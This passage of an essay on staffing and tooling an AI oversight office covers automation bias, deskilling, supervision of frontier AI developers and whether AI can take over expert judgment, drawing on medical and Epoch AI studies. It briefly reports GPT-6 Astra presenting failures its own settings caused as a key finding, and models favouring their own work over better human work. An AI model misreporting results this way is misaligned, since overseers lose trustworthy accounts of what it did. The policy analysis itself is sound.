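Bad advice does less damage overall if it is rare. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on her own. With the figures in the table, AI would improve her average as long as it was wrong less than about one time in six. Good products can do much better. In a trial with eight pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that using AI reduced accuracy in only 0.6% of observations and improved it more often. An agency overseeing AI usually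 can't calculate whether a tool would help its staff, because nobody has a list of correct answers to the hardest questions.

One possible safeguard is to have the AI withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. AI had lowered accuracy by 9 points among those who had used such tools before and by 12 points among those who hadn't. Withholding uncertain answers restored all 9 points for the experienced users but only 3 of the 12 for the newcomers. The newcomers also missed problems at a rate 13 points higher than when they worked without AI. A new reviewer in an oversight office might likewise take the absence of a warning to mean that a file is safe.

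Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Making checks easier may work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An office could therefore link every claim in an AI summary to its source passage. It could also plant a few errors in the summaries and count how many its staff catch.

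People can also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians with a language model did not score significantly higher than those without one (76% versus 74%). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model had better analysis available than they used, and the same would be true of an office limited by its ability to absorb what its tools produce.

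### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Experts may also get worse at their own work when AI does part of it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done *without* AI, in the three months before the change and the three months after.

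Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This comparison can't prove that AI caused the decline. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study also doesn't show whether the skill comes back with practice. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a fast visual skill, unlike weighing a safety argument over several weeks.

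A bigger worry is that an oversight office's junior staff may never develop judgment if AI does the work they would have learned from. Barrett and colleagues write that doing some of the analysis themselves, such as working out how harm could occur, took a lot of time but gave them a deeper understanding and kept them from adopting the developer's view too early. This is one small team's impression, but experiments on learning partly support it.

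In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. But Cruces and colleagues found no loss when they took the assistant away. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better on the follow-up questions than those who hadn't. Among the people with AI, follow-up scores were much higher only for those who both used it heavily and put sustained effort into the task themselves. These experiments lasted minutes or hours, though, and professional judgment takes years to form.

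Many senior specialists join an office from outside, although the worry also assumes that they start out as its juniors. Transformer reports that early recruits to the AI Office's safety unit came from Oxford, Google and the UK's AISI. If those employers automate their junior work too, the supply of specialists could shrink everywhere. Staff can also gain some knowledge only inside the office, such as how one company's safety reports have changed over three years.

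Leaving some work for juniors to practice on may reduce output only slightly. With AI, the small review team in the earlier example needed only 56 of its 350 monthly labor hours. It could do four of its eight monthly reviews by hand, at 70 hours each, and still have 42 hours left. Juniors could write their own assessment before seeing the AI's. They would also need feedback from the experts, who have no free time in that example, so if each practice review took 3 hours of expert feedback, the team's output would fall from 8 reviews a month to 7.6.

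### Hiring and borrowing experts

An office that needs judgment sooner can hire it, borrow it, ask outside panels or assign people to follow single companies for years.

| Remedy | What it adds | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Judgment that stays in the office | Months per post | Pay and nationality rules shrink the field |
| Secondment, a temporary posting from another employer | Recent knowledge of how others work | Faster, if employers agree | People leave, and may have divided loyalties |
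| Outside panel | Many specialisms at low cost | Quick to set up | Officials can ignore the advice |
| Continuous supervision | Deep knowledge of one company | Years | High cost and the risk of capture |

The AI Office has struggled to hire, and low pay is only part of the reason. In September 2025, Transformer reported that the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office also faced pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, and at least two of its staff had moved to AISI that year. The vacancies particularly affect the Office's ability to use specialists' findings, because the people in those posts would explain the findings to senior officials.

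Secondments avoid some of these problems but raise a question of loyalty. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites studies finding that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, so the hope of an industry job needn't make regulators lenient. But it also cites evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Banning such moves reduces the risk but makes the agency a less attractive employer. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so someone on loan from one of them would soon be reading a rival's secrets. It is safer to borrow staff from universities and other regulators.

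Outside panels are cheap, but their value depends on who sits on them and whether officials take their advice. Von Knebel describes an earlier EU expert group on AI ethics that had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The AI Office's Scientific Panel is mostly academic, so industry has less influence there, but officials could still ignore its advice.

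Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected them. The AI Office could do the same with the panel's recommendations, leaving out company secrets. An official who has to explain in writing why she rejected a piece of advice has to understand it first. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise makes an office more dependent on outsiders unless its own staff learn from it, and having to write these explanations would help with that.

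### Supervisors who follow one company

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise these developers the way they supervise banks. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees without first opening an investigation. They can choose responses ranging from informal guidance to delaying a product. Wills argues that this suits a field where nobody can yet write good detailed rules, because supervisors build expertise as they work.

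Some regulators assign a permanent team to each large company. A supervisor who has read three years of one developer's reports would notice if the latest one left out a familiar test, and would know whom to ask. She could also tell officials whether a warning is unusual for that company. A supervisor assigned to OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board in May 2026, though she would still have had to realise what it meant.

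These teams require many staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people, more than the 71 in the AI Office's two main units. The Office would also need broader powers, because the AI Act gives it no standing right to attend a company's meetings.

The greatest danger is capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry instead of the public. Supervisors who meet the same company staff every week may start to see problems the way the company does, and they know the company could pay them much more. Much of their work is confidential, so outsiders may not notice if they are too lenient with a company.

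In a longer paper, Wills lists safeguards from other industries, such as reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait before joining a firm they supervised. But if it takes a year to get to know a developer, a supervisor who moves every five years spends a fifth of her time learning. Replacing three members of a 15-person team each year would at least avoid losing everyone's knowledge at once.

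Wills also recommends examining the same issue across several companies. Critics said that bank supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis focused too closely on individual banks and missed the dangers that spread between them. AI overseers could make the same mistake. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a supervisor who monitored only OpenAI would have missed the evidence that Hugging Face held.

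Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading companies' regular reports. AI could do much of that reading, so supervising an AI developer might take a team of five instead of 15. But a smaller team may also be easier for the developer to capture, because each member's opinion counts for more.

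## Will better AI turn judgment into labor?

Tacit judgment is hard to hand over because the people who have it can't fully write it down. But a machine that learns from examples doesn't need written rules, so it might still pick up a specialist's judgment. If so, the line between labor and judgment only marks what AI can't do yet, and an office's hiring plan based on that line could be out of date within a few years.

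### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor explained why computers had taken over so much clerical work but so little of what managers or cleaners do. A programmer has to spell out every step for an ordinary computer program. People can spell out the steps for calculating a payroll, but they crack an egg into a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph without knowing exactly how they do it, a problem Autor named Polanyi's paradox.

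Autor saw two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a program can follow fixed rules, as warehouses do when they rearrange their shelves for robots. Or they can use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples. Given enough labelled pictures of chairs, it can recognise a new chair without anyone having to define what a chair is. At the time, Autor found the results uneven.

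Computers are now far better at tasks that people can do but can't explain. Phones recognise faces, which was Polanyi's example of such a skill, and language models can write persuasive paragraphs.

Work counts as labor only if someone can specify it beforehand and check it afterwards. Machine learning weakens the first condition, since examples can replace instructions, but someone must still be able to check the work. Developers need some signal of which answers are right to train a model, and an office needs one to know whether it can rely on the result. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' intuition deserves trust only where they have had clear feedback to learn from.

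### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The best evidence that AI can acquire judgment comes from medicine. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of a system that questions patients and orders tests step by step in the journal *Science*. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system got 83% of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

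*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design, which uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published to teach doctors. Whoever is making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one answer.

A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases only the facts someone asks for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

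Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, and another argues against the leading theory. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of estimated costs. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right for $795. Knowing what to ask first is a good example of tacit judgment. But across all the cases, o3 alone scored 78.6% and the panel raised that only to 81.9%, so o3 had most of the skill without the panel.

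The answers could be checked because the journal had published a final diagnosis for every case. Physicians wrote a five-point scale for comparing a proposed diagnosis with the published one. They counted a diagnosis that scored 4 or more as correct, since it would lead to largely the same treatment. An AI judge applied the scale. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on only five.

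The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. All the physicians in the earlier version were generalists, who would normally refer cases this hard to specialists. They averaged just 20%, and they couldn't look anything up. Judging by the 36% in the *Science* study, this restriction seems to have mattered a lot. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation can't show whether patients would end up healthier.

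Still, the result doesn't depend entirely on teaching cases, because OpenAI's o1 model also outperformed physicians on real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The model worked from text alone, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes, while doctors also have to notice how a patient looks and sounds.

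Generalists may be the right comparison for an oversight office. An office that can't hire a biologist needs to know whether AI does better than the staff it already has.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, where there is usually no published answer to compare with (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

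In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work by hand against the standards it applies to employees. A score is the share of those standards that the work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

Epoch published results for six newer models on 17 November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center, though. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

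One mistake from October would be especially dangerous in an oversight office. GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator who made that mistake could tell a government that a model was harmless when the text limit had kept it from answering.

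Fable 5.2's 82% average doesn't imply that it should pass any tasks outright. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. At 97% per requirement, it would meet them all 54% of the time. Models could therefore keep failing nearly every task until shortly before they pass most of them. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, so if Epoch graded both the same way, models may soon pass most tasks.

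The test is also biased against AI. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI does well, the models will always look bad at the remaining tasks.

### Judgment with and without a checkable answer

Both the diagnoses and the research tasks require judgment, but a doctor's diagnosis can turn out to be indisputably wrong, while the choice of a paper's key finding is mostly a matter of what other good researchers think. People can check a judgment if they can find out whether it was right easily enough and soon enough to learn from the answer. Otherwise, they can only compare it with other people's judgment.

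These results suggest that AI is turning checkable judgment into labor quickly and uncheckable judgment more slowly. METR's finding that AI agents did much better when progress was easy to verify is consistent with this. But there are counterexamples for both kinds of judgment.

AI can do badly even when a computer can score the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training technique. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a technique the models had never seen, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Scoring an idea was straightforward, but each trial was expensive and there were countless ideas to try. A diagnostic system, by contrast, can draw on the huge number of cases that doctors have written up.

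AI can also do well where no single answer is right. Many different charts would have satisfied Epoch. epocrates suggests that advanced models may now offer good second opinions on managing a patient's care, where doctors can reasonably choose different treatments. In such cases, agreement among experts can replace an answer key, but not when experts disagree widely, as Anthropic's chemistry experts did about Mythos 5.1.

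For many oversight questions, only one of the two possible answers can be checked. A test in which a model completes a cyberattack shows that it can do so, but a model that fails a thousand times may still succeed with better instructions. Similarly, a reviewer can show that a safety case has a flaw by pointing to it, but can't show in the same way that it has none.

| Judgment | What would show whether it was right | When |
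|---|---|---|
| This appendix covers an older version of the model | Comparing the two documents | Within minutes |
| The model failed only because it ran out of time | A rerun with more time, but only if it succeeds | Within days |
| This company will have another serious incident within a year | Waiting, if the company reports its incidents | After up to a year |
| The remaining risk is too high to allow release | Possibly a disaster, but never a quiet year | Perhaps never |

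AI may therefore become excellent at finding reasons for alarm long before anyone has good grounds to trust it when it finds none. An office that used the same tool to find problems and to rule them out could easily miss this difference, because the tool's record of correct alarms would look impressive.

AI might take over uncheckable judgment too, since people carry skill learned on problems with answers over to problems without them. A doctor who has diagnosed thousands of patients is probably better than a layman at weighing a treatment that nobody has tried. Fable 5.2's gains at Epoch are some evidence that models carry skill over in the same way. But skill on checkable problems evidently carries over much better in some models than in others. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but was 17 points behind on Epoch's own work.

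Nobody has shown that human experts are good at estimating the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, so a model could already be better at it without anyone being able to tell. The office would have no reason to believe the model, and better models won't necessarily give it one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

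### Decisions that someone must answer for

Some decisions would stay with people even if a machine always got them right. Software could easily check whether a company handed over a document by the deadline. But the EU's commissioners would still have to adopt a fine for missing it, because the company is entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it and be held responsible for it.

One useful way to identify the tasks that require more than accuracy is to imagine a machine that everyone knows is infallible. If people would let it sort incident reports, they care only about accuracy there, and AI can take over that task once it is accurate enough. If they would still object to it ordering a company to withdraw a product, they care about something besides accuracy. People will disagree about which tasks belong in each group, and a legislature can change the division.

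Better AI still saves time on such decisions, because it can prepare the file, test the arguments and draft the reasons. But the official has to understand each case herself. If she needs two hours to understand a case well enough to defend her decision, 40 cases take her 80 hours, however good the preparation was. The office could then decide only as many cases as its officials have time to understand.

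### How a regulator could tell that a task has moved

An office can test AI on closed cases, one task at a time, without a general theory of what AI can learn. It could take 60 old files and remove everything that staff wrote after the original review. An AI and a specialist who hasn't seen the case would each assess the same material. Someone would put both assessments into the same format, and outside experts would choose the better one without knowing who wrote it. These experts should be people, because models at Epoch rated their own work above better work by humans.

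The office's own past decisions are a poor standard for testing an AI, because an AI that matches them 95% of the time may simply miss the same problems the office missed. Where the truth came out later, for instance through an incident or a whistleblower, the office should score both its own assessment and the AI's against that.

The files should also include companies that did nothing wrong. Nori and colleagues had no healthy patients among their 304 cases, so they couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who was well. They did hold back the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, in case the models had been trained on the outcomes of older ones. An office needs recent or confidential files for the same reason.

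Sixty files give only a rough estimate. If the judges prefer the AI in 30 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. With an even split on 20 files, the range would be 28% to 72%. The EU AI Office has hardly any closed cases under its new powers, so it would have to borrow files from other regulators or write realistic ones with known flaws.

Before comparing specialists with AI, the office should compare the specialists with each other. It could give the same ten files to two of them separately. If the two disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the AI, the test can't show which of the three is best, and the office will know that it can't check this judgment yet.

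It also isn't enough for the judges to prefer the AI's work on average, since one terrible assessment could outweigh fifty slightly better ones. The judges should count serious errors separately. By the rule of three, an AI that makes no serious errors in 60 files probably makes them in fewer than 5% of similar files. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the task. The office has to repeat the test whenever it switches models.

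Day-to-day records are an easier source of evidence. Suppose specialists change the conclusion of 40% of the AI's drafts in January and only 2% in June. Either the AI has improved or the specialists have stopped reading carefully, and the office can find out which by planting errors in a few drafts.
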